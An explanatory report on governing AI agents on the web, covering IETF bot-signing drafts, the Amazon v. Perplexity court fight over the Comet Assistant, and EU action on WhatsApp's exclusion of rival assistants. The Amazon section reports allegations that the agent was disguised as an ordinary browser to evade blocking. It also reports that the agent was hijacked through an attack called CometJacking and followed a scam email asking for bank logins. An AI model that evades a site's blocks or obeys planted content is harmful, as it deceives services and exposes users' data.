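- Purpose and conduct: a signed request may come from a price comparison tool or from a scraper. A developer with a bad record can drop its domain and start again under another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest developers who want sites to recognize their agents.
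- The user's consent: the signature does not show that anyone asked the agent to buy a ticket. The seller still needs OAuth or something similar for that.
- Which user is involved: a developer would normally sign for all its users with the same key. The June 2026 version, also by Meunier and Major, prohibited keys tied to one person. The September version only warns that such keys expose personal information and allow tracking.

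Adding a second signature does not establish consent either. Meunier and Major give the example of a user, Alice, whose agent fetches a page through a remote browser that another company runs. The agent and the browser both sign the request. The signatures show that both took part, but not that Alice's agent authorized the browser to act for it.

The protocol also depends on each site looking up keys correctly. Suppose an impostor publishes a key on its own domain, and the ticket seller's server stores it without recording where it came from. The impostor can then sign a request with that key and write railhelper.example in the Signature-Agent header. The server finds that the stored key matches the signature and attributes the request to the wrong developer, who has no way to notice. The draft therefore requires the server to confirm that the key came from the address in the request.

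A site learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request. Meunier and Major stress that such a request may come from a person or from a bot that isn't trying to hide.

### The Signature Agent Card

A site that recognizes an agent may still want to know what the agent is for. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a file in which the developer describes it. The authors work at Cloudflare and Amazon. A shortened version of their sample card reads:

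```
{
  "client_name": "Example Bot",
  "contacts": ["mailto:bot-support@example.com"],
  "web_bot_auth": {
    "trigger": "fetcher",
    "purpose": "tdm",
    "rate-expectation": "avg=10rps;max=100rps"
  }
}
```

The `trigger` field separates user-directed agents, which the draft calls fetchers, from crawlers. The `purpose` field describes how the developer will use the data. The sample card describes a fetcher whose purpose is text and data mining, so a developer could declare that it fetches pages for users and also mines them.

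The last field gives the request rate sites should expect, here an average of 10 a second (864,000 a day) and a maximum of 100 a second. Other fields can state which robots.txt rules the bot follows and which pages it usually visits. Guerreiro and colleagues have not settled the format for request rates.

Developers fill in the card themselves and can leave out almost any field. A site can check the stated rate against its own logs, but it cannot see what happens to a page after the agent fetches it. A false statement could still hurt a developer that cares about its reputation, since the card ties the statement to the developer's domain.

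Sites could find cards through registries, which are lists of card addresses that anyone may publish. The operator of a popular registry would have some influence over which agents sites recognize. In their June draft, Meunier and Major noted that a public list of keys raises the question of who controls which keys are added.

### Status and use

The IETF formed the working group on 23 October 2025, according to its *WG Action* (2025). The group planned to send two specifications to the IETF's steering group for approval in April 2026, one for authentication and one for extra information about bots. An operational guide was to follow in August.

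The group missed both April dates. In June 2026 the signature protocol was still an individual draft by Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, which the group had not adopted. They last revised that draft on 18 August, and the group adopted the protocol on 1 September. The new version is intended to become a formal standard and requires the Signature-Agent header, which the June version only recommended. According to the draft's status page, it has not yet gone to the steering group. The charter page lists no document for the August guide.

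Some developers began signing requests without waiting for the standard, so Meunier and Major let sites accept an older form of the Signature-Agent header that agents already in use still send. Programmers have written implementations in PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust, and Cloudflare relies on signed requests in its pay per crawl service. But most web requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major advise sites to keep their address checks and reputation systems while signing spreads.

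### Objections to identifying every bot

Objections nearly halted the work at the start. At a meeting in Montréal 12 days after the group formed, several engineers asked what problem it was meant to solve, according to the IETF (2025) minutes. The chairs skipped the detailed presentations to discuss that question. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, concluded that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

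One worry was about bots that need to go unrecognized. Daniel Gillmor imagined a bot from Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organization, that checks what prices a shop shows to an anonymous visitor. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can block it or show it different prices. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, add other bots that sites might want to block:

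- Government sites might block bots that track law enforcement activity.
- Employment and housing sites might block bots that look for discrimination.
- Shopping sites might block price comparison bots.

Signatures also make requests traceable, so a site can link everything that one developer's agents have done and limit or block those agents together. A signature reveals little about any one user of a popular assistant, but a journalist who signs requests from a personal domain reveals their identity. Meunier and Major respond that anyone who does not want to be identified should not use the protocol.

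That answer holds only if signing stays voluntary in practice. The draft gives sites no reason to distrust unsigned requests but leaves the decision to them. A site under heavy load from bots might well slow all unsigned requests. Gillmor predicted that if bots and sites continue their "cat and mouse game" anyway, the main effect would be a fast lane for well-resourced providers.

To use that lane, small developers would need a domain, a key directory that stays online, and software that signs requests and replaces old keys. This is cheaper than buying a block of IP addresses, so signatures may be an improvement for a small developer that already wants sites to recognize its agent. The extra work is more of a burden for developers who would otherwise not need to identify themselves. Alissa Cooper said in Montréal that commercial companies would be "just fine" and that the group should focus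 on independent good actors with fewer resources.

Mark Nottingham, who compiled a list of uses for the group, saw advantages in identifying bots but warned that it could lead to centralization, because bots build up reputations over time. A site has good reason to trust a crawler it has known for years over a new agent, and a newcomer can get the software more easily than the reputation. Cooper also doubted that identity is a good substitute for judging what a bot does.

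Companies that filter traffic could gain power in a similar way. The protocol does not require them, because key directories are public and any site can check a signature without registering anywhere. But few small sites will want to maintain rules for thousands of agents, and many would probably leave this to Cloudflare. If Cloudflare's default rules refused an agent's domain, that agent would lose access to every site that kept the defaults. The group promises in its charter to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and to address the effects on the web's openness, but the guide that was due to cover this is late.

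### Limiting bots without identifying them

Eric Rescorla argued in Montréal that the group should protect sites from heavy traffic without letting them single out particular bots. In July 2026 he and Richard Barnes, of Cisco, published a revised design for doing this, Anonymous Bot Authentication. It shows a site that a bot belongs to an approved set and limits how much the bot can request, but conceals which member of the set it is. The design relies on anchors, organizations that vet developers and vouch for their bots. Under the design:

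1. The developer registers with an anchor and meets its conditions, such as owning a domain, being a registered company or paying $100.
2. The anchor gives the bot a signed endorsement, which the bot can use at any number of sites.
3. On its first visit to a site, the bot sends a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid endorsement. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.
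4. The site learns which anchor vouched for the bot, and that nobody has used the same endorsement there during the current period.
5. The site gives the bot an anonymous credential with a usage limit.
6. The bot presents the credential with its later requests. The site can block it once it reaches the limit, but cannot link the requests to each other or to the developer.

The rate limit would be useless if a bot could keep asking for new credentials. To prevent this, the proof in step 3 includes a code called a nullifier, tied to the site's domain name and the current period. If the bot reuses an endorsement at that site in the same period, the code is the same and the site can refuse. The design is also meant to stop two sites from matching their records of one bot. Rescorla and Barnes point out that the nullifier in the scheme they build on doesn't appear to include the site's identity,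 which might prevent a bot from using its endorsement at more than one site.

Suppose a site allows each credential 1,000 requests a day. A developer with one endorsement gets 1,000 requests, whichever machines or network addresses its bot uses. If the anchor charges $100 per registration and does no other checks, the developer can register twice more and get 3,000 requests a day for an extra $200. If one developer needs only a news site and another needs only a shop, they can also lend each other their unused allowances. Strict registration would make it harder for a developer to register more than once, but would also keep out more small developers.

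Anonymity also takes away tools that sites have with signed requests:

| What the site wants to do | Signed requests | Anonymous Bot Authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the number of requests | Yes, for each developer's key address | Yes, for each credential |
| Block or admit one particular bot | Yes | No |
| Review what one bot has done | Yes | No |
| Match a crawler to its name in robots.txt | Yes, through its domain | No |
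| Admit only bots that meet a condition | Not from the signature alone | Yes, if an anchor checks the condition |

If a bot misbehaves within its limit, the site cannot use the credential to identify that bot. The site can lower the limit for every bot from the same anchor or refuse them all. Rescorla and Barnes accept that some abuse becomes harder to detect, such as a bot trying stolen passwords on many accounts. Sites can still use IP addresses and other clues to find such a bot, but those clues also weaken its anonymity.

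The choice between the two systems depends on what the agent is doing. The operator of a timetable site who is concerned only about load doesn't need to know whose agent is making a request. A ticket seller who has to investigate a fraudulent purchase does need to know, and the buyer has usually given up her anonymity already by logging in or paying. The working group has so far considered both approaches, and the July meeting agenda gave each 40 minutes (IETF, 2026). Meunier, who co-wrote the signature protocol, also helped write the scheme that Rescorla and Barnes build on.

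Even with anonymous credentials, someone would still control admission. Rescorla and Barnes compare anchors to the certificate authorities that vouch for secure websites, where many sites rely on a few authorities. If sites accept the same few anchors, each developer needs only a few endorsements, but each of those anchors gains influence. A large company that filters traffic could run its own anchor and refuse to endorse a developer, which would shut that developer's bots out of any site that accepted no other anchor. But the company could not easily favour a bot at one customer's site and exclude it from another's. The proposal is at an early stage, and Rescorla and Barnes say it has not yet had significant security analysis.

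## Shopping through a user's account: Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon is suing the AI search company Perplexity over an agent that works inside the user's own browser, a kind that signed requests cannot expose. Amazon says an agent may not enter a customer's account without Amazon's permission, even if the customer has agreed. In March 2026 a federal court in California sided with Amazon, and in August an appeals court sided with Perplexity. Both ruled only on whether to stop Perplexity while the case continues, so the main dispute is still open.

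### How the assistant makes a purchase

Comet is a web browser that Perplexity released in 2025. It runs on the user's computer, much as Google Chrome does, and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the appeals court's opinion, describes how the two work together. If a user asks the Assistant to reorder printer ink from Amazon, the steps are roughly these:

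1. Comet requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it on the user's screen.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers along with the user's instruction.
3. Perplexity's servers reply with the next step, such as which button to click.
4. The Assistant takes that step in the browser, which sends the next request to Amazon.
5. The cycle repeats until the ink is ordered.

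Perplexity's servers determine how to navigate Amazon's store, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court decided the appeal on the second fact, and took its clearest account of that fact from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The EFF, a digital rights group, filed the brief with Mozilla and three other organizations in support of Perplexity.

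### From the first warning to the appeal

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's shop. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that the companies had already agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents, and that Perplexity later resumed it with an agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser.

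The disguise concerns Comet's user-agent text. Perplexity chose not to use text that would have let Amazon detect when a customer had switched on the Assistant and block it. Amazon did identify and block the Assistant once, and the companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the text to regain access.

On 31 October 2025 Amazon (2025) sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop, and sued on 4 November. In its complaint, Amazon compared Perplexity to a burglar and argued that a trespass is still unlawful if it "involves code rather than a lockpick", according to MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025). Some press accounts, including Engadget's, date the suit to March 2026, when Amazon won its first ruling.

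Judge Maxine Chesney made that ruling on 9 March 2026, after indicating at a hearing that the decision was close. She granted a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains one side until the court decides the case. It required Perplexity to keep its agent out of password-protected Amazon accounts and delete the data it had collected, according to Search Engine Land's *Court restricts Perplexity’s AI shopping bot from accessing Amazon*. Chesney delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal. The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, put it on hold on the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

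Three judges heard the appeal on 11 June and overturned the injunction on 4 August. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, which left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

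### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. Congress passed the first version in 1984 to protect government and financial computers, and in 1996 extended it to almost any computer connected to interstate business. It is mainly a criminal law, but a company can also sue under it. Amazon had to show that Perplexity:

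1. intentionally accessed a computer;
2. did so without authorization, or went beyond what it was authorized to do;
3. obtained information by doing so;
4. obtained it from a protected computer, which includes one used in interstate commerce;
5. caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

A claim fails if any one of these is missing. Because people can also be imprisoned under the same wording, courts apply the rule of lenity and resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour, even in a civil case. Amazon made a similar claim under a California law, and the appeals court rejected it for the same reason it rejected the federal claim.

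### The earlier cases

Amazon relied most on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a site that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. As part of a promotion, it had messages sent to its users' friends inside Facebook, with the users' consent. Power continued after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. The court held Power liable because its users' consent did not entitle it to continue once Facebook had refused. If an AI agent is like Power, Amazon's letters to Perplexity should settle whether Perplexity was authorized. The district court was the first to apply the case to AI agents, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*.

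The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* helped Perplexity. A police officer had searched a licence-plate database for a private purpose, and the court held that misusing a database he was allowed to open did not break the Act. In its reasoning, the court described "access" as entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a file or folder. Perplexity argued that it had never entered Amazon's system because none of its computers had connected to Amazon's.

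*hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) concerned a data company that had copied LinkedIn profiles anyone could view. The Ninth Circuit doubted that the Act covers pages open to the public. That doubt does not help Perplexity much, since its agent visits pages that require a login. In Perplexity's case, the appeals court cited *hiQ* for its view that the Act is meant to stop people from breaking into other people's computers.

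Perplexity also cited *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 district court case about a browser extension that recorded what users saw on Facebook and sent it to BrandTotal. The court found that the extension did not access Facebook's computers, because it only collected data that Facebook had already sent to users. The Assistant does more, as the Ninth Circuit acknowledged, because it clicks through Amazon's site.

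### How the two courts reasoned

| Question | District court, March 2026 | Appeals court, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who accesses the account? | Perplexity, through Comet | The user, with the Assistant as a tool |
| Is the user's permission enough? | No, Amazon must also agree | Not decided |
| Did Perplexity obtain information by access? | Yes, private account details reached its servers | Not decided |
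| Did Amazon lose $5,000? | Yes, in staff time spent on detecting and blocking Comet | Not decided |
| Would Amazon suffer lasting harm without an order? | Yes, because Perplexity would continue | Amazon's evidence is weak |
| Whom would an order hurt more? | Amazon has more to lose, since Comet still works on other sites | Perplexity, which spent large sums on the product |
| What is in the public interest? | An injunction | No injunction, to protect consumer choice and a new technology |

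The district court focused on the second question and spent little time on the first. McCarthy (2026) recalls in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that he had called its decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the Act to agents. But the district court had a precedent for this approach. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit assumed that Power accessed Facebook and discussed only whether it had authorization.

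The appeals court reasoned in four steps. First, the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, so the Assistant itself cannot break the law. Second, access means entering a computer system. Third, the user enters Amazon's system through the browser, while Perplexity only receives screenshots and sends back instructions. Fourth, even if Amazon's reading is reasonable, the rule of lenity weighs against it. The court added that Amazon's reading might make ordinary customers criminals for helping Perplexity get in.

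The outcome depends on the third step, since a company also counts as "whoever" and the first two steps therefore don't decide between the user and Perplexity. Amazon has a serious reply to the third step. A user who asks for printer ink does not choose which pages to open or which buttons to click. Perplexity's servers determine that, and Amazon argued that the party directing the agent should be responsible for what it does. According to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025), Amazon said in an earlier filing that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and does the sending and receiving itself.

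Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Safari does not decide what to buy, so the comparison understates what the Assistant does. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested a different analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity the key and Perplexity enters. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to Stockopedia. The panel, which included Tung, adopted the analogy of a user with a tool.

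The weakness of this result is that it depends on which computer sends the request. Amazon receives the same order whether Perplexity's servers send the instructions through a customer's laptop or directly. But the court had good reason to be cautious with a criminal law that Congress wrote decades before such agents existed. It said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and limited its ruling to the evidence in this case.

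The ruling also leaves *Power Ventures* intact. If a developer does access a service, the user's permission may not be enough once the service has refused access.

### Agents that work differently

The August opinion covers an agent that runs in a browser on the user's machine and carries out a task the user has just given it. The opinion does not resolve the questions raised by other designs.

| Type of agent | Does the opinion decide it? | Where its reasoning points |
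|---|---|---|
| Runs in the user's browser, as Comet does | Yes, but only provisionally | The user accesses the service |
| Runs on the developer's servers | No | Probably towards access by the developer |
| Acts on a schedule | No | Depends on where it runs and who controls it |
| Keeps the data it collects | Only in part | Keeping data is not access in itself |
| Uses an account of its own | No | Probably towards access by the developer |

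A cloud agent is the most important of these, because many developers run browsers on their own servers. Such an agent connects the developer's computer directly to Amazon's, so the developer could not use Perplexity's main defence. The developer could still argue that the customer is the one entering Amazon's system, using a rented computer. If a court rejected that argument, it would have to decide whether the customer's permission was enough, and *Power Ventures* would favour Amazon.

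A scheduled agent might reorder ink every two months without asking the user. If it runs in her browser, the technical facts are the same as in Comet's case, and she chose the schedule, but she may be asleep when the agent places the order. The longer an agent works without her, the easier it is to argue that its developer controls it. The appeals court left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity could control the Assistant closely enough to be the one accessing Amazon's servers.

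Liability under the CFAA depends on whether the defendant obtained information through unlawful access, and storing screenshots afterwards does not create such access. Under the opinion, receiving screenshots is not access by itself, but the opinion does not discuss how long Perplexity may keep them. Users may have their own claims. In November 2026 a group of them sued Perplexity, alleging that Comet sent their browsing histories to its servers even after they had opted out, according to Kim (2026), in *Perplexity AI Misled Comet Users On Privacy, Suit Says*.

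If Perplexity opened an Amazon account in its own name and bought goods there for its users, Amazon could close that account and tell Perplexity not to return. Perplexity could hardly argue then that one of its users, rather than Perplexity itself, was accessing the site.

Amazon might also argue that a developer is liable for someone else's access. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* cites *Ryanair v. Booking Holdings*, in which the airline sued over data scraped from behind its login. The court held that a company that directs, induces or controls another party's violation may also be liable, rejecting Booking's argument that the Act applies only to whoever carries out the access. To use this argument against Perplexity, Amazon would first have to show that its own customers had broken the Act, which the appeals court was reluctant to suggest.

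### Security, shopping and advertising

Amazon's security argument begins with the passwords and card details in its customers' accounts. Amazon said in its letter that Perplexity claimed broad rights in its terms to collect such information but disclaimed responsibility for protecting it. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the complaint cited reports of an attack called CometJacking, which takes over the Assistant to steal data. The complaint also cited a report that Comet followed a link in an obvious scam email and asked its user for bank login details.

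Perplexity replied that login details stay on the user's device (Insurance Journal, 2025) and later said it had fixed the security problems. The appeals court found Amazon's evidence limited. Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the risks, according to Perplexity, and only one of his examples involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon.

The concern still matters, because Amazon is less likely to spot a hijacked agent if it cannot tell which orders come from agents. But this is a better argument for requiring agents to identify themselves than for excluding them all. The two are hard to separate in this case, because Amazon wanted the Assistant to identify itself and could then have blocked it. A developer has little reason to identify its agent if doing so only gets the agent blocked.

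Amazon also said that the Assistant makes shopping worse because it might not choose the best price and did not let customers add an item to an existing delivery. The court thought this harm too vague to justify an injunction. It also questioned how much customers would blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it.

Perplexity says Amazon's real concern is advertising. Its statement, quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, said that agents "don't have eyeballs" for the ads Amazon shows shoppers. Amazon also has its own shopping assistants, including Rufus, which recommends products, and Buy For Me, which buys from other brands within Amazon's app. Amazon therefore has a commercial reason to keep rivals out, although that doesn't show that its security concerns are insincere. The appeal did not involve competition law, which governs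 whether a large company may favour its own assistant.

Civil liberties groups were more concerned about the reach of the hacking law than about Perplexity's business. In *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University asked the court to overturn the injunction. They also urged it to reject Amazon's broader reading of the computer-access laws, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. Trade bodies for retailers, news publishers and airlines filed briefs too, because a rule about Amazon's shop could apply to any site with a login.

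The civil liberties groups' position can hold even if Comet is unsafe, because a court can leave a security problem to contract or consumer law without treating the product as a hacking tool. A harder problem for their position is that those laws may work too slowly to protect customers from a careless agent.

### Contract terms and technical blocking

The appeals court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon soon did so with Muse, an AI assistant that Meta launched in September 2026. Amazon began blocking Muse from its shop on 20 September, after Meta refused a request to remove Amazon from the assistant. Users saw a message that said access by "an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

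Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also says Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage, so it cannot see them.

The message also told customers that they had agreed to these conditions. An advantage of a contract claim is that Amazon does not have to prove that anyone broke into a computer. But a contract normally binds only those who accept it, so the terms are easiest to enforce against the customer, and the agent's developer may never have agreed to them. Amazon could argue that the developer has persuaded its customers to break their contracts. The August opinion leaves room for such arguments because it does not address whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions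 under other laws, including tort law, which covers civil wrongs outside contract.

Amazon at first suspended customers' accounts but later reversed course, according to IAPP. Stopping the agent with a popup and leaving the account open costs Amazon less than suspending the account, because Amazon keeps the customer.

Amazon can block only the agents it recognizes. It evidently recognized Muse, even though it says that Muse does not identify itself. Comet's return after an earlier block shows that a block may not last, whatever the reason for the change in its user-agent text. Blocking also costs money, and Amazon's evidence of loss in March included the staff time it spent on tools to detect and block Comet.

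If courts enforce terms that ban purchasing agents, services will regain much of the control that the August ruling denied them. Users would face milder consequences than under the CFAA, because breaking a shop's terms can lead to a closed account or a claim for damages but is not in itself a crime. Small agent developers could still be in much the same position as under the CFAA, because they would need each shop's permission.

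### The amended suit

On 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. It accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. Constantin describes both the block and the complaint as relying on contract law rather than hacking law. But the accusation could also affect the hacking claims, because the August ruling depended on how the parties had described Comet.

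Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. That claim would be easier to reconcile with the August opinion, because an employee who uses Amazon's site for work is acting for Perplexity, and the company could not attribute the visit to a customer.

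*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead. Amazon still has to prove those claims. The August opinion describes a browser that connects to Amazon from the user's machine rather than from Perplexity's servers. If Amazon can show that the iPhone and iPad versions work differently, the court could, without contradicting the Ninth Circuit, find that Perplexity accesses Amazon through them.

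## Messaging: WhatsApp's exclusion of rival AI assistants

Competition law is central to the dispute over WhatsApp, though it played no part in the Amazon appeal. In January 2026 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, excluded other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the app and kept its own, Meta AI. Meta later readmitted the rivals for a fee, but the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, considered the fee equivalent to a ban. In June the Commission ordered Meta to give rivals free access while it investigates.

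### How an assistant uses WhatsApp

Businesses use the WhatsApp for Business API to link their own software to the app, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). A shop might use it to send order notifications. The developer of an AI assistant can use it to let people chat with the assistant as they would with a friend, without installing another app. The exchange works roughly like this:

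1. The user sends a question to the assistant's WhatsApp number.
2. WhatsApp passes the question through the API to the developer's servers.
3. The developer's AI model writes a reply.
4. The developer sends the reply back through the API, and it appears in the chat.

Meta distinguishes between template messages, which have a preset form, and service messages, which a business writes freely in reply to a user. A business can send service messages only within 24 hours after the user writes. Almost everything an assistant writes in a conversation is a service message. Under the prices in effect from July 2025, Meta charged for marketing and login templates but not for service messages, according to Deutsche Telekom's *WhatsApp Pricing Updates effective July 1, 2025*. A company whose assistant only answered its users therefore paid Meta nothing for the replies.

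The API gives the assistant its own number, not control of the user's account. In the train errand, the user could ask the assistant about departures, but the assistant couldn't use the API to write to Sam in her name. The dispute is therefore about whether an assistant may talk to its own users on WhatsApp. Even if rival providers won, the API would not let their agents send messages as the user.

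### From a ban to a fee to free access

Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's API on 15 October 2025. The new terms banned AI assistants if AI was the main service on offer, but allowed them if it was incidental to another service, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). A travel agency could still use a chatbot to answer questions about bookings, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT. The ban applied immediately to new providers and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones. OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft all ended their WhatsApp assistants, according to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation* (2026).

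The Commission opened an investigation on 4 December 2025 after complaints from the French start-up Agentik, a Spanish rival and the developer of the assistant Poke, according to GDN Online. On 9 February 2026 it sent Meta a statement of objections, which formally set out its case, and warned that it might intervene before finishing the investigation.

On 4 March Meta announced that it would let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp in Europe for 12 months if they paid a fee. According to Dataconomy, Meta hoped this would remove the need for immediate intervention. The Commission sent a second statement of objections on 15 April, provisionally concluding that the fee had the same effect as the ban.

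Meta then dropped the fee for a month from 13 May to give both sides time to reach "a quick and fair outcome", according to The Star's *Meta seeks to avoid EU fine with free WhatsApp access* (2026). It also offered a longer-term arrangement in which rivals would start paying only after sending a certain number of messages, according to Aaj News' *Meta offers AI rival chatbots limited free WhatsApp access*. Interested parties had until 18 May to comment.

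On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore, within five working days, the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access. The order lasts until the Commission reaches a final decision or until June 2029 at the latest, according to Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026). The Commission published the full text of the decision (case AT.41034) on 20 October.

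### The test for interim measures

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. Being dominant is lawful in itself. Investigations into abuse have no legal deadline and can take years, so a 2003 EU regulation lets the Commission impose temporary orders, known as interim measures. It must show two things:

- At first sight, the company has broken competition law.
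- There is an urgent need to act, because competition may otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm.

"At first sight" means the Commission can act on a provisional finding and reach a different conclusion later. The second condition concerns harm to competition, so one start-up losing customers isn't enough. If Meta disobeys the order, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

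The Commission had imposed interim measures only once since the power became available in 2004, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* (2026). In 2019, it ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop applying exclusivity clauses in its contracts with six major customers. The Broadcom decision established that interim measures can address harm that builds up gradually, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* (Mondaq, 2026). This helped the Commission act against Meta, because rival assistants would probably weaken over months rather than disappear overnight.

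The Commission used ordinary competition law rather than the Digital Markets Act, its law for the largest platforms, although that Act also covers WhatsApp. Hausfeld suggests that the Commission may have done so to act quickly.

### Dominance, refusal and urgency

The Commission's first finding was that Meta has been dominant in the market for consumer communication apps in the European Economic Area (EEA) since at least January 2023. The EEA consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Steptoe explains that the finding relies on WhatsApp's large number of users and on network effects. People find it hard to leave a messaging app when their friends and family use it, and a new app has little to offer until enough of them have joined.

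The second finding was that Meta had refused access to infrastructure that it had developed for other companies and previously opened to them. When a company refuses access for the first time, the Commission generally has to show that competitors cannot do without that access. Steptoe writes that the legal threshold can be lower when a company withdraws access it had already given.

A 2025 judgment by the EU's highest court on Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in a car, also supports the Commission. Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025) explains that the owner of a dominant platform built for sharing with other developers may have to make their apps work with it, even if the platform is not indispensable to them. The owner can refuse on objective security or technical grounds, and can ask for appropriate payment.

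Meta could object that this approach punishes openness, since a company may prefer never to open an interface if it must then keep admitting rivals. This is a fair concern about the rule's long-term effect, but less convincing for WhatsApp, because Meta built the API to earn money from other businesses and let AI assistants use it until it had its own assistant to promote there.

The third finding was urgency. Assistants are still competing for their first large groups of users, and the Commission thinks small companies can still challenge large ones. Ribera warned that without an order the market might have "tipped" before the investigation ended, meaning that one company would have gained a lead others could not overcome. This prediction is harder to test than the first two findings. The law lets the Commission act on a risk of lasting harm because evidence of the harm itself would come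 too late to prevent it.

### A price that works as a ban

The fee Meta announced in March ranged from €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the country. It applied to each service message an assistant sent, so an answer split into three messages cost three times as much. Meta had already introduced a fee of €0.0572 in Italy in February, according to Neowin's *Meta to begin charging for third party AI chatbots on WhatsApp*. In Brazil the rate was $0.0625, according to *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe and Brazil* (2026).

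For a user who receives 300 replies a month, or about ten a day, the developer would owe Meta:

| Where the user is | Fee per message | Monthly fee for 300 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest European country | €0.0490 | €14.70 |
| Italy | €0.0572 | €17.16 |
| Most expensive European country | €0.1323 | €39.69 |
| Brazil | $0.0625 | $18.75 |

The developer also has to pay for its staff and the AI model. Ribera called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no further details, according to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026).

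Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant costs €20 a month and one user in 20 subscribes, so the developer earns an average of €1 per user a month. If each user receives 300 replies a month, the fee is about 15 times that income in the cheapest country and about 40 times in the most expensive. Even if the developer limited WhatsApp access to subscribers, it would have only €5.30 left from each subscription to cover all its other costs in the cheapest country, and in the most expensive it would lose €19.69 per subscriber before paying for anything else.

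Whether the developer can recover the fee depends heavily on how much people use the assistant. Someone who receives ten replies a month would cost the developer between €0.49 and €1.32, which a business might recover from advertising or an occasional sale. But a general-purpose assistant is meant for daily use, and under a per-message fee its most frequent users cost the most. The developer could limit each user to a few replies, but that would give people a good reason to switch to Meta AI, which is in the same app.

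A seller that sets its price too high normally loses customers, which gives it a reason to lower the price. Meta had less reason to lower its price, because if a rival left WhatsApp, the rival's users might switch to Meta AI. Meta's own assistant faced no comparable cost, since any fee Meta charged itself would stay within the company.

The fee also applied only to AI developers. Under the March version of Meta's pricing policy, other businesses could still reply for free during the 24-hour window. A travel agency's chatbot could send 300 AI-written replies at no charge, while the developer of a general-purpose assistant paid for each one. Meta can charge the two differently because messages sent through the API come from registered business numbers. Its billing system labels the assistants' messages `general_purpose_ai` and reports their number and cost by country.

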